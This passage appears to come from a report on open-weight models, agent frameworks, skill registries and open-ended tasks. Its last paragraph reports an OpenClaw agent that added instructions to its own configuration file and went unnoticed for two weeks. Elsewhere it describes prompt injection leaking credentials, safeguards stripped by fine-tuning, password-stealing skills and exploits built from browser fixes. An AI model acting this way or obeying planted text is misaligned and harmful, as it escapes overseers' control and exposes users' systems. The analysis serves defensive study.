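Kimi K2, released in July 2025, is harder to classify. Its licence was the MIT text plus a requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, prominently display the name "Kimi K2". A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's License-discuss mailing list reported, in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, that some people considered this incompatible with the definition of open-source software. The G7 definition doesn't settle the matter. It says an open-source licence permits use, inspection, modification and redistribution "without restrictions", but the ministers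 cannot have meant this literally, because even the MIT licence requires people to keep the copyright notice. K2 is Open Weights AI if the display rule counts as a notice, and Weights Available AI if it counts as a commercial restriction.

All four levels cover only models, not tools, memory or instructions, so the framework around an open-weight model can still be closed. For example, Z.ai tested its own GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code.

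### Where the definitions disagree

The Open Source Initiative (2026), which has its own Open Source AI Definition, helped draft the G7 document and points out where the two differ. Under the Initiative's definition, a developer may describe the training data instead of publishing them. The G7 accepts a description only for data that the developer legally or technically cannot share.

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights and all its code under the MIT licence, along with a full account of the training data, but withholds the data because they took years to assemble. The model is Open Source AI under the Open Source Initiative's definition but only Open Weights AI under the G7's levels. A model whose developer publishes the weights but no training code or information about the data gets the same G7 label. The G7's rule is stricter and gives developers a stronger incentive to share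 data, but its label doesn't reflect the company's other disclosures, which an auditor would find useful.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into three classes according to which components are released under suitable open licences. "Open Model" covers the weights, the architecture and documents such as evaluation results. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training and testing, and "Open Science" adds the datasets and a research paper. GLM-5.3-Flash is Open Weights AI in the G7's terms however little documentation Z.ai publishes, but it qualifies as an "Open Model" only if the documents are complete. Even with complete documents, it would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of Open Source AI if, like most frontier releases, it came without the training pipeline. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would not qualify as either "Open Model" or Open Source AI because of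 their licences.

People who use these models disagree along similar lines. Lee and colleagues analysed 134 posts, with their comments, from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run models on their own machines. Some members accept "open source" only for a model that others could rebuild from its code and data. Others judge openness by the licence, since software licences never required every asset in a program to be open. Members whom Lee and colleagues call pragmatists are happy with any release they can use. A firm that wants to run a purchasing agent shares the pragmatists' interests. It needs the weights and a licence that covers its use. A scientist who wants to know whether a model has already seen the test questions needs its training data.

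### What published weights change for an agent

An agent built on a closed model depends on the model's developer for every prompt its framework sends. The developer can refuse the request, suspend the account or replace the model. With published weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without dealing with its maker, as Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out about K3. K3 needs a lot of computing power because it has 2.8 trillion parameters and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, so most customers will rent it from a hosting company. When Willison wrote, seven companies were already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price.

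Anyone who has a model's weights can also alter its safeguards, because the training that makes it refuse certain requests is stored in the weights. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo this training, and an attacker can get the model to write the examples itself. Methods that try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data works better, since there is then nothing to recover. But this protects agents less than chatbots, because an agent can retrieve the missing material through its tools. Closed models are also vulnerable, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service and customers can use it to override safeguards.

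Published weights also let outsiders study the model separately from the product around it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that a closed product may contain hidden instructions, filters, a search engine and more than one model. If such a product behaves oddly, nobody outside can tell which component is responsible. With the weights, a researcher can run the model alone, see the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and examine its internal states.

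A copy of the weights also stays the same for as long as its owner keeps it. Michaelov and colleagues mention a prime-number test on which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60 per cent. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. An open-weight model can still give different results on different hardware or software, but its owner can control for that.

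A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control to its users. It cannot see how people use the model, trace a misuse to a person or recall copies. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but each user has to choose to install it. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision. Licence terms restore little control because they only affect people who obey them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

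### How far open models trail closed ones

The risks and benefits of publishing weights depend on how capable the models are. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. That is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and the closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. The uncertainty ranges around those two scores overlap, so the average is more reliable than a comparison of any two models. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the average lag at about three months.

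The lag seems to be longer for some skills. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The lag was about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Two government bodies tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found that it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow cyber tasks and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in other cyber tests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's overall estimate of the lag behind frontier models as four to seven months, down from six to ten. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6. It placed the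 model's overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that GLM-5.2 rivalled the newest American models as an agent, and reported that two security companies had found it on par with them on cyber benchmarks. But CAISI judged it significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models. These results may both be right, because the two companies tested investigation and vulnerability discovery, which are only part of what an attacker does. CAISI's assessment was broader, so it is the better guide to the overall gap.

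An open model that trails closed models by a few months can still be much less capable. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in cyber capability, from two closed models. AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

### Evidence on risks and benefits

Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 risky enough to delay its release. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and let vetted security partners test it first, then gave wider access through its own service, and published the weights later that month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

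On 29 October Epoch AI reported that its researchers had gotten GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks that need a single click from the victim. Firefox is an open-source browser, so a fix can be visible in its code before the update reaches users. The researchers succeeded for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly 1,000 dollars each. The report describes a demonstration, not actual crimes, but Z.ai can no longer withdraw the weights used in it.

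How much danger the release of GLM-5.3 added depends on what attackers could already do without it. Tse and colleagues call this added danger marginal risk. It is small if a closed model or an ordinary hacking tool offers the same help cheaply. They concede that most evaluations of open models don't make this comparison systematically, and that small increases can add up over many releases even if each looks acceptable. They expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since the largest models are expensive to run and retrain. But one such group can strip a model's safeguards and pass the result to people who could not have done it themselves.

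Z.ai co-wrote this framework and has a commercial interest in open releases. The framework nonetheless acknowledges their risks and recommends that developers set stricter thresholds for dangerous capabilities in open-weight models than in closed ones.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A flaw in a popular model also spreads to everything people have built on it.

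Most evidence for the benefits of open models concerns access and control. In Lee and colleagues' study, people chose open models for reliability, privacy and freedom from a provider's changes, but complained about the steep learning curve and weaker performance. The study uses enthusiasts' posts up to January 2025, so it is better evidence of why people choose open models than of how much they benefit. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026) reports that after agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company analysed the intrusion with a Chinese open-weight model because closed American models had been unable to do so.

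### The purchasing agent on an open and on a closed model

The manufacturer that needs ten thousand bolts has three realistic options. It can pay for a closed model, run an open-weight model on its own servers, or rent an open-weight model from a hosting company.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model, own servers | Open-weight model, rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the prompts, including the price ceiling? | The developer | Nobody outside the firm | The host |
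| Who can withdraw the model? | The developer | Only the firm | The host, but the firm can move to another |
| Who applies a developer's fix? | The developer | The firm | The host |
| Who decides which suppliers may send quotes? | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| Who decides what the agent may read, order and pay for? | The firm | The firm | The firm |

With a closed model, an update by the developer could change how the agent ranks quotes. The manufacturer would have to notice this itself and then retest the agent. In return, it gets a stronger model and someone else to watch for misuse.

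The manufacturer can run GLM-5.3-Flash on its own servers, test it once and keep that version for years. If it fine-tunes the model on old purchase orders to teach it the firm's habits, it should repeat its safety tests, since fine-tuning could make the model more likely to obey an instruction hidden in a quote. The model's licence allows all of this. Kimi K3's 20-million-dollar clause would affect the company that rents K3 to the manufacturer, but not the manufacturer itself, which sells bolted panels rather than access to models.

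The last two rows of the table are the same for every option. The weights don't determine whether any supplier's agent may send a quote, and a malicious quote can reach an agent built on any model. The permissions that the firm sets in the framework, not the weights, determine whether the agent may only recommend a purchase or also pay for it. The choice of model affects how often such an attack succeeds, and the permissions limit the damage. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against agent hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, which is a reason to compare models before choosing one.

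Published weights also don't settle who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly orders a hundred thousand bolts. The MIT licence supplies the model "as is", without warranty, so the manufacturer would probably get nothing from Z.ai. With a closed model, the manufacturer would have a contract and a company to complain to, though the contract may limit what the company owes. In either case, the supplier has an order from the manufacturer, and which model wrote it makes no difference to the supplier.

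Published weights can affect even a manufacturer that uses a closed model. A dishonest supplier could modify an open-weight model so that it lies readily, then use it to write quotes promising deliveries that will never come, and the manufacturer would see only the quotes, not the model behind them.

### The model and the system around it

François and colleagues generalize from cases like this in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, arguing that openness and safety are both properties of the whole system. A developer can open a system's data, code, weights, documentation and governance to different degrees, so a single label hides these differences. Safety depends on where people deploy the system, its safeguards and moderation, and who oversees it. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* (2026), by one of the article's co-authors, adds that the framework deliberately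 recommends no single level of openness as correct.

For someone who deploys an agent, a model's risk depends on what the agent can access and do. The same copy of GLM-5.3-Flash is fairly harmless in an agent that can only read quotes and draft a recommendation, but much riskier in one that has the firm's bank details and permission to install software. A test of the model alone would give both agents the same score.

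The argument is less helpful to a developer who is deciding whether to publish weights, because no particular system exists yet to assess. Other people will build thousands of systems from the weights, some without a moderation layer or oversight, and the developer will have no say in how they are built. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to test the worst version that a capable outsider could make from the weights. This does not contradict François and colleagues, since the danger still comes from a system.

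## Open-source agent frameworks and agents that accept third-party extensions

The software around the model can also be open in two ways, which people often confuse. A developer may publish an agent framework's source code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. A developer may also let outsiders add tools and skills to an agent, whether or not the agent's own code is public. Suppose the manufacturer wants its purchasing agent to check suppliers' credit. If the framework is open source, the firm's programmers can write a credit check into their own copy. If the agent accepts extensions, they can install one that an outsider wrote, even if they cannot see the agent's own code.

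### What the licences allow

OpenClaw is released under the MIT licence, and a separate notices file covers code borrowed from elsewhere. The software behind ClawHub, the registry where people share OpenClaw skills, has the same licence. Microsoft built an agent product called Scout on OpenClaw and contributes work back, though the licence would let it keep its additions private.

The licence doesn't determine who decides what goes into the next release. The non-profit OpenClaw Foundation promises to keep the MIT licence, but Peter Steinberger, who created the project and now works at OpenAI, still makes the technical decisions. Anyone who disagrees with him can copy the code and develop it separately.

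OpenHands, a platform for agents that write software, releases its core under the MIT licence, according to OpenHands' *Is Claude Code Open Source?*. The code of its enterprise server is also public, but under a free-trial licence that allows 30 days of use in a calendar year, and firms must pay to use it for longer. OpenHands warns in its documentation that this is not an open-source licence. Such code is usually called "source-available".

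The same split occurs in smaller components. Berri AI publishes a library for calling different companies' models. The library is under the MIT licence, except for anything in a directory named "enterprise". OpenWork, an agent product, has an MIT-licensed core and a source-available part for managing organisations. Each release of that part is due to become MIT-licensed after two years. To know whether a framework is open source, a firm therefore has to check the licence of every directory it intends to use.

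### What an auditor can and cannot read

An auditor can read a framework's code to learn what it does by default. For example, OpenClaw's tools run directly on the user's machine in the main session unless the user sets up a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the damage a program can do. In the purchasing agent's code, an auditor could find where the price ceiling enters the prompt and whether the payment tool can run without an employee's approval.

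Many outsiders have read OpenClaw's code. OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. It published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 that reporters rated critical. The valid reports led it to fix faults in authentication, approvals and sandboxing. The security company AISLE describes its own part in Fort in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. It says its AI system found 15 vulnerabilities and helped fix them within a couple of weeks, when millions of people ran OpenClaw and very few audited it. Both accounts come from interested parties, but they suggest that reviewers came because the project was famous, and that a small framework under the same licence may never get an audit.

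If the model is closed, the auditor can read what the framework sends to it and does with the reply, but not how the model arrives at the reply. For example, the code may put "never pay in advance" into every prompt, but the auditor can't tell from the code whether the model will obey when a supplier's quote instructs it to pay in advance. *Clawed and Dangerous* argues more generally that neither static analysis (examining code without running it) nor a limited set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour when an agent meets new inputs. Published weights would let the auditor repeat the tests on an unchanging model, though the weights can't be read like code.

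*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the model matters. It tests AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source agent from Tencent that inspects skills for malicious content, on the same set of real skills with two different models. The agent's F1 score was 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses malicious skills or flags harmless ones. Reading only the detector's code would not have been enough to predict this difference.

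An open-source framework's public code may not contain the loop that runs the agent. By default, OpenClaw runs OpenAI's models through Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so an auditor has to examine Codex as well. The open-source client from OpenHands can operate Claude Code, which then manages its own model, tools and execution, so the client's public code covers little more than the user interface.

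A public repository also doesn't show how a particular user has set the software up. *Agents of Chaos* reports serious failures in six OpenClaw agents that twenty researchers attacked for two weeks. The OpenClaw project objects that the researchers had switched off its guardrails and used no sandbox. Whether or not that objection is fair, the manufacturer's customers would need to see its settings as well as the framework's code.

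### Skills from strangers

A skill is a folder with a file of instructions in ordinary language, and sometimes scripts. An agent using a skill loads the instructions into its prompt and may run the scripts with the agent's permissions. Third parties can also supply tools over MCP. They don't need the agent's source code to write either kind of extension, because the vendor only has to publish the format. Anthropic can therefore keep Claude Code's source code private and still let third parties change what it does on a user's computer.

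Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that 44.3 per cent of the skills on ClawHub in March 2026 contained executable code. The rest were plain text, but even these can cause harm, since the agent may carry out their instructions with other tools.

Permission to modify an agent's code is different from permission to add extensions to it. Users who modify their own copy under an open-source licence normally know what they changed, whereas users who install an extension add someone else's work to a running agent, often without reading it.

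### "Open agentic systems"

*Clawed and Dangerous* uses "open" in the second sense. Of the five properties in its definition of an open agentic system, only third-party extensibility involves outsiders, and none concerns the agent's own source code. A table in the paper applies the definition to sixteen systems. It lists Claude Code and OpenHands as fully supporting all five properties, although Claude Code is proprietary and OpenHands has an open-source core. It also lists Cursor, another proprietary programming assistant, as fully supporting third-party extensibility.

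Aider, a programming agent that volunteers develop in public, scores lowest in the table, with no memory and no third-party extensibility. Of the other fifteen systems, eleven accept third-party extensions fully and four partly. Yet the paper's text names Aider as a representative open agentic system. If the five properties define the class, Aider doesn't belong in it. They could also be read as typical features that a member may lack, but then readers can't infer from the label that outsiders can add tools, which is the only thing "open" referred to.

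The label therefore doesn't show whether anyone can read an agent's code. If a manufacturer wanted an agent it could audit and chose by the five properties, it would pick Claude Code over Aider, even though Aider is open source.

The label also draws attention to the wrong property in some of the paper's own examples. In its opening scenario, a developer asks OpenClaw to summarise the reports people have filed about a software project. One report contains hidden instructions, and the agent leaks the developer's credentials and destroys the project's history. No third party had added a tool. The danger comes from combining untrusted text with broad access, and an agent with the same inputs and permissions but no extensions could fail in the same way. In a later version of the scenario, someone has installed a tool server without checks, so extensibility does contribute to the danger.

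There was little research on that contribution when the paper appeared in March 2026. Of the 50 papers it reviews, only two deal with registries and the supply of tools, and both come from neighbouring fields of computer security. Only one of twelve defences does anything to verify where a tool came from.

### Audits of skill registries

Most audits since then concern ClawHub, which was growing faster than people could review it. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 33,399 listings in March 2026 and 65,175 in June. About 78 per cent of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment, the usual signs that another person has looked at a skill. Among those with readable text, 85 per cent mentioned privileged actions such as running commands, reading files or using passwords. Mentioning these actions is not evidence of misuse, but few people had visibly reviewed skills that ask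 for a lot of access.

Auditors have looked for malicious skills, which harm the user on purpose, and for faulty ones, which contain an accidental weakness that an attacker can use. Liu and colleagues ran the largest search for malicious skills that confirmed its findings by the skills' behaviour, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports their figures. The audits' results vary enormously, largely because the audits measured different things.

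| Audit | Skills examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380, from several registries | Confirmation by behaviour | 157 malicious |
| Yang, Ying and colleagues | 84,560 on ClawHub | Verdicts of one automatic scanner | Scanner advises against installing 45.8% |
| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 on ClawHub | Comparison of three scanners | Scanners disagree on 23,702 |
| Li and colleagues | 48,682 on ClawHub | Automatic screen, then review by hand | 315 with an exploitable fault in their own code |

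Even the lowest count of malicious skills may be too high. Yang, Ying and colleagues rechecked by hand the 157 skills labeled malicious and confirmed 95. They judged 34 harmless and the rest either risky without ill intent or impossible to classify. However, this kind of audit counts only what it can confirm, so it will have missed some malicious skills.

Early in 2026 the share was much higher because of a campaign that researchers call ClawHavoc, in which attackers filled ClawHub with skills that looked like productivity tools but stole passwords. *SkillSieve* (2026) mentions an audit of 2,857 skills that found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from this campaign. Later totals are higher. *SKILLLITE* cites a count by Cisco of more than 800, and *SkillGate* (2026) gives 1,184. Each total supposedly made up about 20 per cent of the registry, which implies a registry of roughly 4,000 to 6,000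 skills. That percentage was accurate for a few weeks at most, because by 20 March the registry had more than 33,000 skills, and the 1,184 would have made up less than 4 per cent of it even if none had been removed.

The high figures at the other end come from automatic scanners. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) likewise finds that ClawHub's own signals mark more than 30 per cent of skills as suspicious or malicious. Scanners often flag a skill for handling a password even when its stated purpose requires one, and some flag harmless uses of a word such as "ignore". In tests by Yang, Ying and colleagues, the best of the scanners that registries use missed 4.9 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8 per cent of benign ones. If one skill in a thousand is malicious, about the rate that the recheck implies, such a scanner would catch 95 of the 100 malicious skills in a registry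 of 100,000 but also flag nearly 17,800 harmless ones. Only about one warning in 190 would be right. The real rates on ClawHub may differ from those on the test sets, but false warnings would have to fall a great deal relative to correct ones before a warning was good evidence that a skill is malicious.

Scanners can also be too lenient. Xiong and Zhang had two people label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts, marking any that deserved a closer look. The three scanners caught between 22 and 61 per cent of these. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files could be matched exactly to an archived version, so the rates apply to that pool, not the whole registry. Wrong warnings also cause trouble for honest developers. In one month OpenClaw closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub, around 460 of which were appeals from developers whose work the automatic flag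 had misjudged.

Li and colleagues read all 3,428 cases that their main automatic checks had flagged, and the labelling took about two person-months in all. Of the 848 skills flagged for a dangerous flaw in their own code, 315 had one. That count is a lower bound, because an extended search found 32 more and some kinds of script were only partly covered.

They then checked whether an attacker could exploit the flaws. In an isolated test environment, they successfully exploited 21 of 22 flaws in skills' own code. They also ran 200 flagged skills with a live agent that read text containing an instruction they had planted. The agent carried out the instruction with 48.5 per cent of the skills, but only 5 per cent of the skills were exploited through a flaw of their own. In almost all the other successful attacks, the agent's command line executed the planted text before the skill had started.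 The framework's developer can fix this by passing the text to the skill as plain data, but the skill's author cannot. If the framework is open source, outsiders can find the weakness in its code and propose the fix, whereas with a private one they have to discover it by experiment. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so a current one might be harder to fool.

Known vulnerabilities in third-party components were far more common but mattered less. Li and colleagues found 1,555 skills that depend on a component with a published vulnerability. In 78 per cent of them, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author uploaded the skill, but the agent's input could reach the vulnerable part in only 3 per cent of all 1,555. Six months later, authors had upgraded or removed the component in 1.7 per cent of cases, although they had released new versions of more than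 half of the affected skills.

### When a skill brings its own model

Some skills themselves call a language model. Li and colleagues describe an e-book skill that sends excerpts to a model, which writes a small program to find the chapters. The skill runs the program and, if it fails, sends the error back so the model can try again, up to three more times. A model that acts, receives the result and tries again is close to being an agent itself. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Guide*, a listing of skills for the registry's maintainers, includes a warning that one of these skills can start a "nested review" with broad authority over the user's machine.

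If the manufacturer installs a credit-check skill with its own model and loop, the purchasing agent is no longer the only agent in its system, but the system does not necessarily have open membership.

There is a good case for saying so, because the system contains two agents whose actions affect each other, and a stranger built one of them. Anyone may publish on ClawHub. If the skill's model runs on the stranger's server, the stranger can also change its instructions at any time without telling the manufacturer. The stranger might even be a supplier, in which case the credit check could secretly favour that supplier's quotes, and the new agent would be working for a different principal.

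However, no outsider joined the system on their own initiative. An employee of the manufacturer chose the skill and can remove it. The skill normally runs on the manufacturer's behalf and under its accounts, much like a finance agent bought from a vendor, and buying an agent doesn't open a system to strangers. Many skills also call a model only once, for example to summarise a page, which makes them tools rather than agents. If every model call counted as a member, hardly any agent system would be closed.

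The second answer seems better for the ordinary case. Installing one skill with its own loop creates a multi-agent system, but a closed one, because the manufacturer decides which agents join. The system stops being closed if the purchasing agent may search ClawHub and install whatever it finds useful, since any stranger who publishes a suitable skill can then add an agent without anyone at the firm approving it. A skill that passes the work to an agent on its author's server is harder to classify, because the manufacturer chose to install the skill but doesn't control the agent behind it.

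The choice of label matters less for the manufacturer's precautions than one might expect. Checking the identity of every supplier's agent is sensible when strangers send quotes, but it would not detect the skill, which acts under the purchasing agent's own name. OpenClaw designed its agents for one trusted person each and warns that anyone who shares an agent also shares its access to tools. A skill from a stranger shares that access too. The manufacturer would have to review the credit-check skill before installing it and after each update, and run it where it cannot reach the bank details or the price ceiling.

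## Open-ended tasks and open environments

An open-ended task is one whose steps or conditions of success are not fully specified before work begins. The manufacturer's purchasing agent could have such a task even if the firm ran its own model, wrote its own tools and dealt with no outsiders. If the request is "Find a cheaper way to fasten these panels", the agent has to decide whether to consider rivets or glue, how strong the joint must be, and whether "cheaper" includes the extra labour. An order for ten thousand bolts by the first of March, at or below a stated price, is not open-ended if the firm also lists the suppliers to ask.

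A task can be open in its steps, its conditions of success, or both. If a programmer asks an agent for code that passes a given set of tests, the agent must find its own steps, but anyone can check the result. The panels request is harder to check because the employee may not know what would count as a good answer until one arrives. In research on learning agents, "task openness" means that tasks appear or disappear during the work, which is a separate matter because each task can be fully specified.

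### The internet and the unmodelled setting

An agent's task can be open-ended whether or not the agent is online, although people sometimes call a task open because the agent has internet access. An agent that copies the steel price from one website every morning has a fully specified task. Redesigning a joint from a folder of drawings is open-ended, even if the agent works on a disconnected computer.

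*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-world evaluation" for a test in which researchers give an agent a long, messy, realistic task and study closely what it does. One of the paper's five criteria, openness, is whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms rather than a sandbox. No single criterion is decisive, and the paper includes two projects that ran in sandboxes, one in which Claude plays Pokémon and another in which Claude agents built a C compiler. Internet access makes open-ended work harder to judge, because an agent may look up a solution instead of working one out. Results from a repeat a year later are not comparable either, because there is more to look up.

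In this section, an open environment is a setting that the agent has no complete model of. The term describes the agent's surroundings, not its instructions. The bolt order can be exact even if the agent has never seen a supplier's ordering system and must work out what each button does. Reid and colleagues use the same name for a governance tier, which concerns who sets the rules rather than what the agent knows.

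### Open-endedness as a research aim

"Open-endedness" is also the name of a research aim, a process that never stops producing new things. The idea comes from the study of evolution and artificial life. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formal definition that later papers have adopted or disputed. Under this definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. An artifact can be anything the system produces, such as a design or a way of playing a game.

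Suppose the observer has seen every artifact up to time *t* and tries to predict the one at a later time *T*. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the expected error of that prediction.

- The system is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T′* with ℓ(*t*, *T′*) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). An observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict.
- The system is learnable if ℓ(*t′*, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*. An observer who has seen more predicts better.

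Hughes and colleagues use a television that shows random noise to illustrate why both conditions are necessary. An observer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, after which nothing on the screen is new. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary channels, each one may be new, but what the observer learned from earlier channels doesn't help predict the next.

By this definition, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was open-ended during its training. Its strategies kept surprising experts, who improved by studying them, and then it found new strategies that beat the experts again. But its task was completely specified, because the fixed rules of Go determine who wins. The panels request is the reverse case, an open-ended task that ends once the agent makes one acceptable recommendation.

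Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty levels off after about a month of training, so they call it open-ended only over that period.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could keep producing new and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They base their definition on the reward an agent can earn. The "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward is the smallest amount of information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action with that expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent's average bit-equivalent grows at least in proportion to time, so the agent keeps needing and getting more useful information.

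Their results cover only bandits, problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. A bandit with a finite number of options is never open-ended. If the manufacturer chooses among five suppliers every week, for example, naming the best one takes at most about 2.3 bits, however many years of records the agent collects. Zhu and Van Roy also construct an open-ended bandit, in which each action turns on any finite number of switches in an endless row. Most switches reduce the reward but some increase it, and there is always another useful one to find.

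*TerraLingua* (2026) raises a more general difficulty. Most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what they will measure, but an open-ended system may produce novelty that nobody thought to measure. The objection applies to the definition by Hughes and colleagues, which requires the observer to fix a measure of error without knowing the system. It is less of a problem for a firm that runs a purchasing agent, since the firm knows that it cares about cost and strength.

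### Three definitions from 2026

Three works from 2026 try to say exactly what is open when an agent does practical work. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, start with a "task episode", which consists of a request, its context, the actions available, the evidence, the rules in force and the conversation so far. An episode is closed to the extent that the conditions for a valid action are already specified, and open to the extent that the agent must resolve them during the episode. They distinguish four gaps:

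- Meaning: what exactly is the request?
- Evidence: which sources may the agent rely on, and how recent must they be?
- Method: which tools and procedures may it use, and how can it undo a step?
- Authority: who may approve the action?

The size of each gap is the probability that the matter is not specified well enough for the action in question. Armesto and Kolb expect that giving a model more time to think helps when the gaps are small, and that asking a question or finding the right document helps more when they are large. This is untested, as the paper reports no experiments. Both are executives at a company that develops agent systems.

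The survey *Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) ranks tasks by "work openness", which is how much of the task world (the relevant objects, interfaces, rules and actors) the agent must discover as it works rather than receive with the request. Answering a question about a supplied passage is near the closed end. In Workspace-Bench, a test of office work, the agent must find out which files matter and how they depend on one another. In a banking test, an agent asked to unlock a customer's card must look up the policy and the card's status to learn that a security hold forbids it.

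Xu and colleagues distinguish openness from persistence, which concerns when the agent's responsibility ends. A bolt order that waits three days for an employee's approval is persistent even if the agent has nothing left to discover.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines an open environment as one in which the agent must interpret observations and tools without a complete task-specific model of their relevance and effects. Unpredictability alone does not make an environment open, since every computer network has to handle it. Foster contrasts agents with older planning programs, which search for a plan within a formal description of every state and action that engineers wrote beforehand. An agent must decide while it acts which observations matter, what a tool will do and whether it can reverse the effect.

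### The definitions applied to the purchasing agent

The three definitions agree about the simplest purchase and disagree once anything is left out.

| Version of the purchase | Armesto and Kolb | Xu and colleagues | Foster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact order, all rules in the prompt, known suppliers fill in a form | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| The same, but the agent must find the spending limit among the firm's documents | Unclear | Partly open | Partly open |
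| The same as the first, but suppliers reply in free prose | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Open |
| "Find a cheaper way to fasten these panels", with a fixed table of options and prices but no required strength | Open | Mostly closed | Closed |

The spending limit is a hard case for Armesto and Kolb. It could count as already specified, since the rules in force are part of the episode from the start. But in their main example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip under an existing travel policy, and they still call it an open-world agent because it must first connect the request with the policy. Whether the limit is specified depends on whether "specified" means that someone has written the rule down or that the agent has it.

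Foster gives the most weight to free prose. A supplier may write that it "can normally manage early March", and the agent has no model built for the task that can determine whether that is a promise. Armesto and Kolb would see little openness here if the company has already decided that only a definite date counts as a promise.

In the panels example, the agent has nothing to look up and no unfamiliar tool to interpret, so its environment is closed under Foster's definition. He discusses underspecified goals separately. Xu and colleagues assume that the task has a stated objective and completion conditions. Only Armesto and Kolb's definition clearly makes this case open, so it is the closest to the ordinary meaning of "open-ended task".

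The remedies differ too. A better index of the firm's documents would help the agent find the spending limit, and a form with a required date field would remove the ambiguity in the quotes. Neither would establish how strong the joint must be, which an engineer has to decide.

### Testing, authority and success

Open-ended work is hard to make safe partly because nobody can test all of it before deployment. Foster compares agents with programs that keep a group of servers in a desired state. Engineers choose such a program's response to each situation in advance, so they can inspect and test it. An agent given an open-ended task plans its actions after it receives the goal, so before deployment engineers can test only the system that will produce the plan. The manufacturer could test its agent on a thousand bolt orders and learn little about what it would do with the panels, where it might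 order glue samples or write to a competitor's engineer.

If a system also changes itself, even a good test result can go out of date. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness and argue that verifying safety once is then not enough, because a later, more novel output may exceed the acceptable level of risk even if today's does not. They acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use and that their examples are early signs. According to one report, an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

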